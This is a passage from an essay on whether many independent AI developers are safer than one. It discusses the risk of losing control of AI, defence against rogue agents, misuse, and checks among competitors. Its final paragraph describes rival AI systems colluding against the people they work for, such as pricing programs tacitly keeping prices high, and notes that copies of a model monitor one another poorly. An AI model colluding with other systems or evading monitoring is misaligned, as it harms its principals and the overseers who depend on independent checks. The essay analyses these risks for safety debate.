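A single developer would also have a 10% risk of losing control of its AI. Five independent developers are about four times as dangerous as one if a single uncontrolled AI is enough for a catastrophe, but about eleven times safer if three reliable AIs can contain two bad ones. Disagreements about multipolar worlds are often about whether attack is easier than defence.

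Drexler is hopeful about defence because he thinks a superintelligent agent would have no special power in a world already full of equally capable services. Even an ability that would be astonishing today gives its owner dominance only if others lack it. He suggests that governments use those services to search for possible attacks, build defences with a large margin of safety before dangerous agents exist, and watch for physical threats. This depends on preparation that competing states may not manage. The security services he imagines would also need to monitor potentially dangerous people everywhere, and whoever ran them would have much of the power that a multipolar world is supposed to divide.

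The most obvious argument against having many developers is misuse. Drexler himself warns that advanced services could empower criminals and other bad actors, and if four companies refuse to help a terrorist, a fifth might still agree. The usual reply is that a single developer can also misuse AI, on a far larger scale and with nobody able to stop it. Both arguments are right, but they concern different dangers. Concentration helps prevent a small group from making a virus with a chatbot's help, but it also makes a coup by the developer or its government more likely to succeed.

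Supporters of a multipolar world also say that rivals check one another's power. Customers, staff and whole countries can turn to a competitor, and companies have good reasons to expose a rival's secret abuses. Anthropic's survival after the Pentagon blacklisted it suggests that these checks are real. But they mainly protect those with something to bargain with. In the eighteenth century, for example, Prussia, Austria and Russia preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

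Variety can also limit the damage from any one mistake, but when one model is clearly the best, it leaves some users with a worse one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind, such as hiring, and find the common objections weaker than critics suppose. Their case is less reassuring for electricity grids or armed forces, because a hidden flaw in the software of every grid could cause blackouts everywhere at once, whereas a hiring system's errors affect particular applicants.

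A world with many competitors may also be unstable. They may neglect safety as they race, and each may give its agents more authority because a rival has done so. An order of several great powers could be temporary if one eventually pulled ahead. Agreements and regulation could slow these processes, but they are harder to negotiate among ten developers than among three.

Rival AIs might cooperate against the people they work for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion among AIs fairly easily by using systems that differ from one another. This is a second reason to value independence among AIs, since copies of a model are poor at monitoring another copy.
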